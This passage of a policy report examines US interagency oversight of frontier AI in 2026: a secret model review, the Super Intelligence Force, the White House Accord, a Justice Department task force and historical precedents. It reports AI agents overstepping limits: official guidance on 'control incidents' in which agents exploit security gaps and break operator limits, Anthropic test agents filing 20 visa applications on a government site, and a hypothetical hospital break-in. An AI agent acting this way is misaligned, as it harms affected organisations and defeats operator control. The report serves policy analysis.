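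The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls contradict Trump's clause against licensing. They probably do not contradict it legally, because the clause covers only Section 3 and Lutnick used a different power. That distinction made little difference to customers who lost Fable 5. The think tank accepts that restricting the models may have been legitimate. It worries more about favouritism, because a President who controls early access in secret could give a new model to his own party before an election, or hold back one company's model while a competitor in which he or his family has invested releases its own. It offers no evidence that Trump has done either.

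Supporters of the review can point to its speed and how little it formally requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concluded that the order broadly continues the government's reliance on voluntary testing and existing powers. The administration had a framework in 60 days, while the EPA took almost nine years to turn its first draft on engineered microbes into a binding rule. If a rule about AI models took that long, the models it described would be obsolete.

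There is a good case for keeping part of the review secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well on them, and hostile governments would learn which abilities worry the agency most. A Semafor columnist writes that no one yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the framework is better understood as giving the government a head start on what is coming. In cyber warfare, that head start is worth more if rivals don't know about it. The columnist admits that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines.

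These arguments justify hiding the benchmark, but they do not explain why a small company cannot read how to submit a model, how long the review takes or who conducts it. Tillipman, who supports confidential testing, makes much the same distinction. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication in September. A company that has seen the framework can plan a launch around it, while its smaller competitors have to guess what the framework contains.

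Whether the review amounts to licensing, meaning permission that a company must have before it can act, depends on the month. In June, Anthropic needed such permission to serve foreign users and, in practice, to serve anyone. In July, OpenAI acted as though it needed permission, though no official had shown a law that required it. Since August there has been less evidence. OpenAI submitted Astra and released it, but the review has been too secret for outsiders to know whether OpenAI could have gone ahead over an objection.

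Companies might have stronger procedural rights under a real licensing system. A foreign buyer under CFIUS review knows the deadlines, and courts have held that it may see the unclassified evidence against it if it stands to lose property. Under Trump's order, a developer has no right to see the NSA's assessment of its own model, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate", and it cannot use the order to sue. It can complain to the White House, and the largest companies have shown that a phone call there can change a policy.

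### CAISI moves closer to the White House

By October the administration had renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarised the report, an unnamed White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

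A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Mythos became public. If the official is right, the White House was already helping to run the centre before Trump signed the order, and its dispute with Commerce was more about how well shared control worked than about whether to share it. Neither official's account is neutral, because their offices were competing for influence at the time.

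The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had also written the Center for American Progress's article.

Three days later the testing agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies defined a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks through limits its operator has set. An attack that an outsider tricks an agent into carrying out does not count, because someone instructed it. The agencies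 advised companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security, and to build ways to stop agents quickly.

The practices include reporting, so they fill part of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, though companies can ignore them. CAISI and the NSA also worked together publicly on this safety advice, after months of mostly secret joint work. Such advice differs from the assessments of particular models that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing.

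By then Trump had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy through a new Super Intelligence Force. The NSA continued to receive information from the companies, and on 2 December it announced that leading AI developers had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the agency's call to upgrade encryption, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the next day officials and companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The disclosure is encouraging for a system that depends on cooperation, although a company has much more to lose by reporting that its own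 model has gone wrong than by reporting a problem with encryption.

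## The Super Intelligence Force, October to December 2026

The model review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 involved three departments and had no chair. On 4 October he put one official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating all federal AI policy. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do about them. Counted from the announcement, its report is due about 1 February 2027.

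"Super intelligence" in the force's name means artificial intelligence, not a machine cleverer than people. Five days earlier, in Executive Order 14434, Trump had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and had given the new term the definition of AI already in federal law (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order does not mention a task force.

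### An intelligence chief in the chair

Trump announced the force in a social media post. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists three other officials on it: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

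The White House released few other details, so most public information about the force's structure comes from press accounts of its charter. According to those accounts, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor are vice chairs. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, take part from outside. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times.

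Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, also reports that officials expect industry to remain the main means of managing risk. Officials can extend the force beyond 120 days or transfer its work to an agency. A long extension might run into the one-year funding limit that Congress set in 1944 for bodies it has not approved. Moving the work into an existing department would probably avoid the limit.

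Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is an unusual choice to lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The director has no vote on CFIUS. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had been seeking a bigger part in evaluating advanced models. Clayton's appointment gives them one, and it gives the force a chair who can see classified evidence about how foreign hackers are using AI. But an intelligence director is used to keeping secrets, and companies already complain that they cannot read the rules of the June review.

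But he has spent most of his career outside intelligence. He took the job only in August, after working as a corporate lawyer, a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during his time there, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). He knows how a regulator with legal powers deals with companies, though he does not have those powers in his new job.

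Clayton's authority over the other members is also limited. Vance outranks him, and Hegseth and Bessent run their own departments and answer to the President. But Clayton has a short route to a decision, because Wiles, the chief of staff, sits on the force and receives its findings. If the Pentagon refuses a request, he can raise it with her directly. It is not publicly known whether the charter sets a voting rule or what happens when members disagree.

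### Powers on loan

Several members of the force run agencies with considerable legal powers.

| Official | What the official or agency can do |
|---|---|
| Clayton, national intelligence | Coordinate the intelligence agencies and oversee their shared budget programme |
| Ferguson, FTC | Act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices |
| Hegseth and Michael, Pentagon | Set terms for the AI systems the military buys; Hegseth's department includes the NSA, which designates covered frontier models |
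| Bessent, Treasury | Chair the committee that reviews foreign investment |
| Kupor, Office of Personnel Management | Help agencies recruit and manage technical staff |
| Vance and Wiles, White House | Take a dispute to the President (neither runs a regulator) |

The force itself cannot fine a developer, license a model, sue, or require a company to report an accident. Under the reported charter, it is to recommend ways for the government to respond better using the powers that agencies already have.

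Those authorities leave gaps. Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, and the developer quietly fixes the fault. The FTC could act if the company had deceived its customers or treated them unfairly, and the Pentagon could act if it had a contract with the company. If neither applied, the force might persuade the Justice Department to investigate the break-in as a crime, but prosecutors might struggle to show that any person intended it. Clayton could call the company's chief executive but could not order the company to disclose what happened.

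It is also unclear whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick belongs to the force. Hindustan Times does not name him in its incomplete list of members. His department imposed the June export controls on Anthropic and houses the government's AI testing centre. If he is not a member, the force will have to negotiate with a department that controls much of what the force needs.

The renaming of AI shows how much more easily a President can direct agencies than companies. Within weeks the National Institute of Standards and Technology was changing its communications, and the Pentagon had renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office had also removed most of its leaders' names from its website.

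In late November Trump wrote that the SEC would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory as well. To bind companies, the SEC would probably have to write a formal rule and analyse its costs, and companies could argue in court that the rule violated their freedom of speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Requiring companies to change how they train their models would be even harder. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, but only Congress can enact one.

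### Twenty visa applications

The force held its first meeting in the week of 12 October. The members adopted the charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to examine three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control of models and accountability for them. This account comes from *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published by the conservative news site RedState.

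The council can supply scientific knowledge that the force's leaders lack. But Sacks co-chairs it, and he reportedly helped stop the stricter review order in May. He will therefore help oversee the risk study and then join the discussion of how to respond. His view may be right, but the study would be more convincing if someone without a known position on regulation ran it.

Clayton's most forceful act so far concerned Anthropic. The New York Times reported that AI agents the company was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said in an interview on 17 October that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He also said that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible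 if its product hacks a website.

He did not cite a law that required Anthropic to do this, and it is unclear how the company responded. Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate anyway. It knew from June how much one letter from the Commerce Department could hurt it, and refusing to repair damage to a government website would look terrible. Such a demand may well work on a company with so much to lose, if officials find out about the incident and the repair is cheap. Clayton's statement about responsibility was a political position, and courts would decide who is legally liable.

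He used the case to argue for better incident reporting, which he called a central priority. Under its reported charter, the force will examine whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Such a requirement could give the force real influence, because officials now often depend on companies being willing to admit that something went wrong.

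The usefulness of a reporting duty would depend largely on what companies had to report. People constantly try to talk chatbots out of their safety rules, so requiring a report of every attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. A narrower duty might cover only attempts that succeeded and exposed a dangerous ability. The force would also have to choose who receives the reports and whether the public sees them. It can recommend answers, but a duty that covers every developer would probably need an act of Congress.

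### The White House Accord

Clayton also wants to carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed this one-page agreement on 29 September with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

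Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, meaning how closely their behaviour matches what the developers intend. The monitoring covers training and use, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A board committee receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

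This closely resembles how public companies check their accounts, which Clayton knows well from the SEC. He told the Wall Street Journal that he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and he has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve. But banks and listed companies take part in that dialogue under laws that let regulators demand records and impose penalties, and Clayton's approach has no such laws.

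The difference matters most for the outside audit. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. They will meet regularly to write standards and best practices themselves. Until those standards are written, one company's auditor might spend months trying to make a model misbehave while another's reads the company's own test reports, and both companies could truthfully say they had passed an independent audit.

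A company that breaks its promise could still face legal consequences. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that regulators or private parties could accuse a signatory of unfair or deceptive practices, and that the SEC could act if a public company materially misled investors by departing from its commitment. Government contracts might also begin to require the same controls, even from companies that did not sign.

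This gives Ferguson an important place on the force. If a signatory told customers that it had an independent auditor but had never hired one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case for deception. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Trump can dismiss an FTC commissioner who resists bringing such a case. A promise of "robust internal controls" would be much harder to enforce, because a company could argue that almost any serious effort was robust. A developer that never signed has made no promise for the FTC to enforce, although the signatories wrote that every company training and deploying frontier models should have these controls.

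Clayton said after the October meeting that the force had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the Accord. Administration officials met the Accord's signatories again on 3 December. The better test of the protocol will be whether each company names its auditor and whether that auditor finds anything the company did not already know.

The companies also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Having signed the Accord, they will find it harder to tell Congress that internal controls and outside audits are impractical. This may be the Accord's main value, even if the force achieves little with it directly.

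### The Justice Department's own task force

Soon after Trump's announcement, the Justice Department created a matching unit, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche set it up in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department made it public on 5 November. Blanche or two officials he chose, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, will chair it. The FBI and the divisions responsible for criminal, civil, antitrust, fraud and national security cases each send a representative. The unit also takes over the open matters and staff of an AI task force the department formed in January, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

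Blanche told it to organise the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, keep investigations from interfering with each other, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. It will also advise on new legislation and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's force.

A unit like this can help a department respond faster. Without one, if Clayton learned that criminals had stolen a powerful model, he might have to find out whether the FBI, the National Security Division or a local US attorney was handling the case. Two of them might be investigating the same people without knowing it. A single contact who could speak for the whole department might give him an answer the same day.

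But the same contact can control what the force learns and whom it talks to. The Fahy Committee had this problem in 1949 with the Defense Department's personnel board. The Justice Department could likewise answer a difficult request by saying its task force is considering the matter. Some protection of this kind is proper, since prosecutors should not let a White House policy group decide whom to charge.

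Under Blanche's memorandum, the department's own lawyers should also notify the task force, when it asks, that they are seeking to open an investigation involving AI, and notify it again before they bring charges or settle. Blanche wrote that this should not slow cases down, and he allowed exceptions for emergencies. National Law Review (2026) expects some delay anyway, and adds that companies' lawyers will have a second venue, besides the local prosecutor's office, in which to make their case. A well-connected developer might use that venue to persuade senior officials to drop a case. The notification rule does not appear to give the task force a formal veto, but a prosecutor may drop a case after hearing that the Attorney General's deputies have doubts about it.

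### Critics and the next Congress

Democrats in Congress want safeguards that the government can enforce, and they do not think a task force is a substitute. Speaking to CNN, Representative Lori Trahan criticised the force for having no lasting strategy that Congress had approved. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity.

The administration responds that heavy regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead, and that this lead makes the country safer. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, arguing that a leading country can better handle dangers from its adversaries. He wants candid talks that keep the government informed without holding developers back. Trump said after meeting the companies that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super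 Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

Clayton's argument is reasonable for foreign adversaries. It does not help much with accidents at American laboratories, such as the visa applications, which happened while American companies were already among the leaders. It also does not answer Trahan's point about durability, since Trump can dissolve the force at any time and the next President could ignore its recommendations. The administration could meet both objections by using the report to propose a short law, for example on incident reporting. Such a proposal would fit Clayton's public statements.

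Any such proposal will go to a very different Congress. Early counts from the 3 November elections gave Democrats at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. He and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) both predict that the new majorities will investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. These predictions are the commentators' own, not plans that Democratic leaders have announced.

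The new majorities will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so they cannot pass AI laws that Trump opposes. But they can demand documents, call officials to testify and attach conditions to spending. They may get more cooperation from Ferguson and Kupor, whose agencies depend on Congress for money, than from the White House. The White House may refuse to cooperate, as Vice President Quayle's council did with Congress's auditors. About four weeks after the new Congress meets in January, the force will deliver its report to Trump and Wiles, who have not said whether they will publish it.

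## What moved resistant agencies across the cases

The Super Intelligence Force has all four features of an interagency body without enforcement power: the executive created it, its members have competing interests, it has a mandate, and it has no legal means to compel anyone. Several earlier groups lack at least one of these features, as the second column of the table shows. Times run from the group's creation unless the cell gives another starting point.

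| Body | All four features? | Legal basis | Members | Decision rule | Default outcome | Power it could borrow | Main resister | Result | Time to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Employment Practice Committee | No (private members) | Executive orders | Private citizens | Directive, then referral to the President | Employer keeps its hiring rules | Contract clauses; wartime seizure law | Southern railroads | Railroads refused; Philadelphia transit company trained Black drivers | Three years in Philadelphia |
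| Fahy Committee | No (private members) | Executive order | Private citizens | Recommendations to the President | Old Army policy stays | President's command of the Army | Army | Army opened jobs and dropped its quota | 20 months; five years for integration |
| Federal Radiation Council | Yes | Executive order, then statute | Department heads | Majority vote on advice | No federal limit | Labor Department's contract law | Atomic Energy Commission; mining companies | Split vote, then a loose limit | Eight years |
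| CFIUS | Until 2007 | Executive order; statute from 2007 | Departments and White House offices | Consensus | Deadlock goes to the President | President's power to block deals, from 1988 | Foreign buyers | Companies accept conditions or withdraw | 13 years to get the power; now up to 120 days a deal |
| Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee | Yes | White House charter | Four agencies | Agreement, with no tie-breaker | EPA rule stays on hold | Budget office's review of rules | EPA | No agreement | None in four years |
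| Classification appeals panel | No (binding votes) | Executive order | Six officials' appointees | Majority vote | Secrecy before a vote, release after it | President's control of secrets | CIA | Regularly overrules agencies | Ten years for one document |
| Frontier model review | Nearly (no single committee) | Executive order | Three departments | None set | Developer may release | Export controls; federal purchasing | AI developers | Two models withdrawn and one launch delayed, both outside the formal review | Under four weeks |
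| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | Presidential announcement and charter | Officials from several agencies | Not public | Nothing changes | FTC and Pentagon powers, among others | Too early to tell | Report pending | Due about 1 February 2027 |

The Fahy Committee and the classification appeals panel got the clearest results from agencies that resisted them, but neither has all four features. Fahy's members had no departments to protect, and the panel's votes bind agencies because the President delegates to it his authority over classified information. The groups that fit the four features more closely did worse. The radiation council was slow, the biotechnology committee never reached agreement, and CFIUS could do little until Congress let the President block takeovers.

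### When the resister is a government agency

Senior support is of little use to a committee that doesn't know what it wants the agency to do. In the Fahy Committee's case, the most important factor was the support of the President, who could give the Army orders. The White House told the Army that its next policy would need the committee's approval in practice. But the committee had also worked out exactly which Army rules the President should ask the Army to change. The biotechnology dispute eventually reached a group with the Vice President's backing, and that group could not agree on a definition of a new microbe either.

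The Fahy Committee got its information from the Army's own personnel records, which it could access independently. The radiation council also had good data, from the study of miners, but it still split over how much to spend on preventing a poorly measured risk, which no records could settle.

The council's tie led only to another meeting, but when CFIUS deadlocked over U.S. Steel, the case went to President Biden by a fixed date. That escalation produced a decision, though not necessarily one based on the committee's analysis.

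When the radiation council tied, Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz acted under a law that his own department administered. A body that has to borrow enforcement power can do so fastest when the member that wants action already holds it. The biotechnology committee relied on the budget office's review of new regulations, which could stop the EPA's rule but could not produce a better one.

The appeals panel has the best default of the group, because its decision stands unless the agency that lost the vote appeals. The CIA's veto from 2003 to 2009 reversed that default but left the panel's members and voting rule unchanged. This is the closest thing to an experiment in these cases, but the panel works too slowly for the result to be clear. Deadlines for agencies work much less well than the default, because an agency that misses one faces no penalty.

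Publicity worked for the Fahy Committee when a leaked message embarrassed the Secretary of the Army into cancelling the message. A newspaper story about a dying miner also brought Wirtz into the radiation dispute. Both men could correct the problem themselves once they knew about it. The government's AI testers cannot use publicity in the same way if, as reported, officials have told them to stop publishing assessments.

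### When the resister is a company

Presidents have much less control over companies than over agencies. The Fair Employment Practice Committee and CFIUS could both refer an uncooperative company to the President, but the threat was far more credible from CFIUS once a statute let the President act on its referrals.

A company also has to believe that officials will use their legal powers. During the war, departments could have cancelled the contracts of employers that discriminated, but they put weapons production first. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers, and Anthropic complied at once.

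Publicity has moved some companies but not others. Fujitsu gave up its bid for Fairchild Semiconductor amid public opposition, while the railroads still refused to change after public hearings. Fujitsu was trying to expand in the United States during a trade dispute, whereas the railroads already had their customers and the support of white unions.

Companies can also control what officials know. Buyers send CFIUS detailed filings because they want the protection that clearance gives them, while officials overseeing AI depend largely on voluntary testing and reporting.

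Congress made the largest difference in the company cases. It gave the President his power over foreign takeovers in 1988 and ended the Fair Employment Practice Committee by cutting off its funding. Congressional support mattered less to the Fahy Committee, which dealt with an agency that Truman already commanded.

### A small group that worked

*Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) examines the Active Measures Working Group, another group that had to win over reluctant agencies. This part-time interagency team exposed Soviet disinformation in the 1980s. The State Department set it up in 1981 under Dennis Kux, a career diplomat. It had no budget, and its members came from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency, which ran public information programmes abroad.

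American offices overseas sent in forged documents and suspicious news stories, analysts at the State Department and the CIA checked them, and the group published what it could prove. Its first report was four pages long, but the State Department distributed 14,000 copies. The group's best-known target was the story that the US military had created the AIDS virus. A pro-Soviet Indian newspaper printed the claim in 1983, and in 1987 alone it appeared in more than 80 countries. That year the group published a detailed rebuttal. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained angrily about the rebuttal to Secretary of State George Shultz, and within days the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story.

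The group first had to persuade its own government. Many State Department officials thought that answering a lie only gave it attention. The CIA and FBI feared that publishing intelligence would expose how they had obtained it. In the winter of 1981–82, an analyst compiled a report on Soviet officials whom other countries had expelled, and the CIA objected to releasing it. A colleague helped him find the same kind of information in public sources, so the group got its report without having to overrule the CIA.

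Schoen and Lamb consider senior support necessary but far from sufficient. Mark Palmer, one of the officials behind the group, started another group the same year to promote democracy among the Soviet Union's nationalities. Senior officials ignored its papers, and it soon ended. But many Reagan administration groups with senior backing also failed. Schoen and Lamb credit the first group's success to capable people, to chairmen whom other agencies trusted to put the national interest above the State Department's, and to a narrow mission. The group took only cases it could expose convincingly with unclassified or declassified evidence. Congress also helped by requiring reports from the group and by moving the work to another agency after the Secretary of State tried to stop the group's output.

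The study gives good evidence that the group was productive, though it relies partly on interviews with former members, who had reason to remember the group fondly. The evidence for its larger claims is weaker. Schoen and Lamb think the group helped bankrupt the Soviet Union by driving up the cost of disinformation. The number of forgeries the group detected rose from four in 1980 to 12 in 1983, but it may simply have become better at finding them. They also accept that Gorbachev might have changed course without the group.

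The group asked less of its members than the Fahy Committee asked of the Army. The CIA had to share information and sometimes agree to publication, but it did not have to give up a policy it valued. When the group's mission did conflict with their agencies' interests, most members sided with their agencies.

### The audit office's eight practices

GAO, Congress's audit office, has tried to draw general advice from experience like this. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) recommends that agencies working together do eight things:

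- define common outcomes
- ensure accountability
- bridge organisational cultures
- identify and sustain leadership
- clarify roles and responsibilities
- include the relevant participants
- make use of each other's resources and information
- put agreements in writing and keep them up to date.

The list updates one from 2012, which drew on more than 300 earlier GAO reports, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Key Features of Cross-Agency Collaborative Mechanisms*. For the new version, GAO reviewed research published between 2017 and 2022. It also interviewed nine specialists and six senior officials who had won a presidential award, and asked the officials to validate and update the old list. Its analysts then coded 58 recent GAO reports for examples of the practices helping or their absence doing harm.

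The list is a useful summary of what experienced people believe, but it is not a test of whether groups that follow the practices do better than similar groups that don't. Asking successful officials to validate an existing list also tends to confirm it.

The practices also suit willing partners better than resistant ones. The biotechnology committee had a chairman, the main agencies and a signed promise from each member to abide by its recommendations, but it lacked a common outcome. GAO says that a group may need to stop operating if its members cannot agree on one. That advice is sensible for willing members, but an agency that wants to avoid oversight could end the group by continuing to disagree.

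According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025), GAO has since asked Congress to require interagency groups working on certain high-risk problems to write collaboration plans based on these practices. Congressional committees could then at least hold the members to the commitments in their plans.

### Thirty years of security standards

The Interagency Security Committee has had much longer to win agencies' cooperation. President Clinton created it in October 1995, six months after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, to set security standards for civilian government buildings and oversee compliance. It has all four features of the bodies this report studies. Clinton ordered agencies to comply with its policies, and few could object to the goal of protecting federal employees from another attack.

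Seven years later, GAO's *Building Security* (2002) found that the committee had made little or no progress on a compliance strategy or on overseeing security measures. The committee had once gone about 18 months without meeting, and it relied on one part-time staff member. In 1998 all its members, including its chair, the General Services Administration (GSA), approved design standards for new buildings. An official at GSA, which manages government property, held the standards back until 2001 because he thought they would make it harder to acquire property. He told GAO he did not know whether he had the authority to do this.

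The Department of Homeland Security later took over as chair, but compliance remained a problem. In 2017 GAO found four agencies behind on the standards, including Customs and Border Protection and the Federal Aviation Administration, according to Government Executive's *Is Your Office Secure?* (2017). The committee began sending agencies an annual questionnaire in 2019, but for several years it did not check the answers.

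The Federal Protective Service, which guards about 9,000 federal buildings, inspects them against the committee's standards and recommends improvements such as cameras and fences. The agencies in each building then decide whether to accept. Marroni (2023), in *Federal Facilities*, told the Senate that the service had made more than 32,000 recommendations since fiscal 2017. Agencies had not answered more than half of them, and the service's records showed that they had carried out fewer than 1,800, or under 6 percent. (The true figure may be higher, because nobody knew what had happened to the unanswered ones.)

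Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. GAO's *Federal Facilities* (2023) reports that blast protection for one building's windows would have cost $1.8 million. In shared buildings every agency has to pay its part, so one agency without funds can stop an improvement that the others want. Officials also complained that 45 days was too short to get estimates and meet. Inspectors suspected that committee members also avoided answering because they did not want to be on record as rejecting a recommendation. If they didn't answer, the service recorded only "no response".

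In November 2023 President Biden replaced Clinton's order. The White House's *Executive Order 14111* (2023) makes a senior official in each agency responsible for compliance. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to set benchmarks, require regular reports and verify compliance where the risks are greatest. The committee must report the results to the White House every two years. The order repeats the instruction that agencies "shall cooperate and comply" but sets no penalty for refusing. Two days later officials told the Senate that the order would help but that further steps could be taken, according to Government Executive (2023).

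The committee has since become better at finding out who complies. According to later updates to GAO's audit, it added questions about security improvements to its questionnaire and began checking buildings. In its first trial, completed in May 2024, it found that most buildings lacked proper documentation of the risks accepted when a required measure was left out. It planned to review more than 100 buildings that year.

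In April 2026, GAO's *Facility Security* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs, a committee member, still had not fully carried out the committee's standard. GAO investigators had carried a prohibited weapon into 30 of the department's medical facilities, and staff did not detect it at any of them. The 30 facilities were not a representative sample, and full compliance might not have stopped the investigators. But the department had not yet taken some of the standard's basic steps, such as documenting which security measures it would adopt. By June it had given GAO a plan with target dates running into 2027.

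GAO has no enforcement power either. By inspecting, publishing its findings and reporting to Congress, it got the committee to check compliance and the department to write a plan. It has changed what agencies write down faster than it has changed what happens at hospital entrances.

### How far these comparisons can go

Eight bodies and two outside examples are too few to show how much any lever contributes, especially since groups often used several at once. The Fahy Committee had Truman's support, the Army's records and a friendly newspaper within the same few months, so there is no way to tell whether it would have succeeded with only two of them.

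These cases are also well known because they produced hearings, lawsuits, audits or memoirs. A committee that settles its disputes by telephone may be more effective than any committee described here and leave almost no record. Much of the surviving evidence comes from people with a stake in how the events are judged, such as Wirtz, the EPA's officials and the Fahy Committee's own executive secretary.

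All the examples are American, and they depend on a President who can direct departments and a Congress that can fund or abolish a committee against his wishes. In a parliamentary system, where the head of government usually controls a majority in the legislature, the Fair Employment Practice Committee's opponents would have found it harder to cut off its funding.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without each body. The Army might have integrated in Korea anyway, and the states were already improving the uranium mines. Comparing a single body before and after a change, such as the CIA's veto or the 1988 takeover law, is fairer because much else stayed the same. But Congress passed the takeover law because it had become more worried about foreign buyers, and that worry might have made companies more cautious even without the law.

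## Design options for joint oversight of advanced AI

A government that wants several agencies to oversee advanced AI together can set up a council that writes reports, a lead agency that consults the others, a panel that votes, or a committee backed by a President who has the legal power to suspend a model. It could instead give the whole job to one regulator.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in two weeks. Testers at the National Security Agency (NSA) conclude that the model can break into a power company's network without human help. Testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, try a similar attack and find that the model gets stuck until a person corrects it. Officials from seven departments and offices meet to discuss a 30-day hold on the release, and six lean towards it. Commerce opposes the hold because it trusts its own testers and thinks a month's delay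 would help Chinese competitors.

### A council that reports

A council that could only record both findings and send the President a recommendation could not stop the developer from releasing the model before the President read the recommendation. The Super Intelligence Force works roughly this way.

Congress has favoured the same design inside the Pentagon. The compromise text of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead the committee, and its members would include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee would write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any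 that now exist, including how commanders could override them. The deputy secretary must report the findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027, about when the Super Intelligence Force's report is due.

Because the members all work for one department, the Secretary can settle their disputes and adopt their advice for the military's own systems. But the committee would have no say over the commercial release in the example.

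Agencies don't have to follow such a council's recommendations, but officials can later tie them to something agencies cannot avoid, such as an audit or a budget request. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traces how this happened with the cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016, officials reorganized federal agencies' annual security audits around the framework's five functions. In 2017, the White House gave agencies 90 days to explain how they were applying it, and those that did poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Contractors followed, and several states gave companies that used such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

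Liu contrasts this with President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012. The Obama administration drafted a law in 2015 to make them enforceable, but industry thought it too strict, privacy groups thought it too weak, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu argues that the outcomes differed because the government controlled its agencies' budgets but had no similar leverage over companies like Facebook. Two cases cannot prove this, but it fits the earlier history of presidents and private employers. Even the successful case took three years to go from guidance to requirement, which is far too long for a model due to be released in two weeks.

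### A lead agency that must consult

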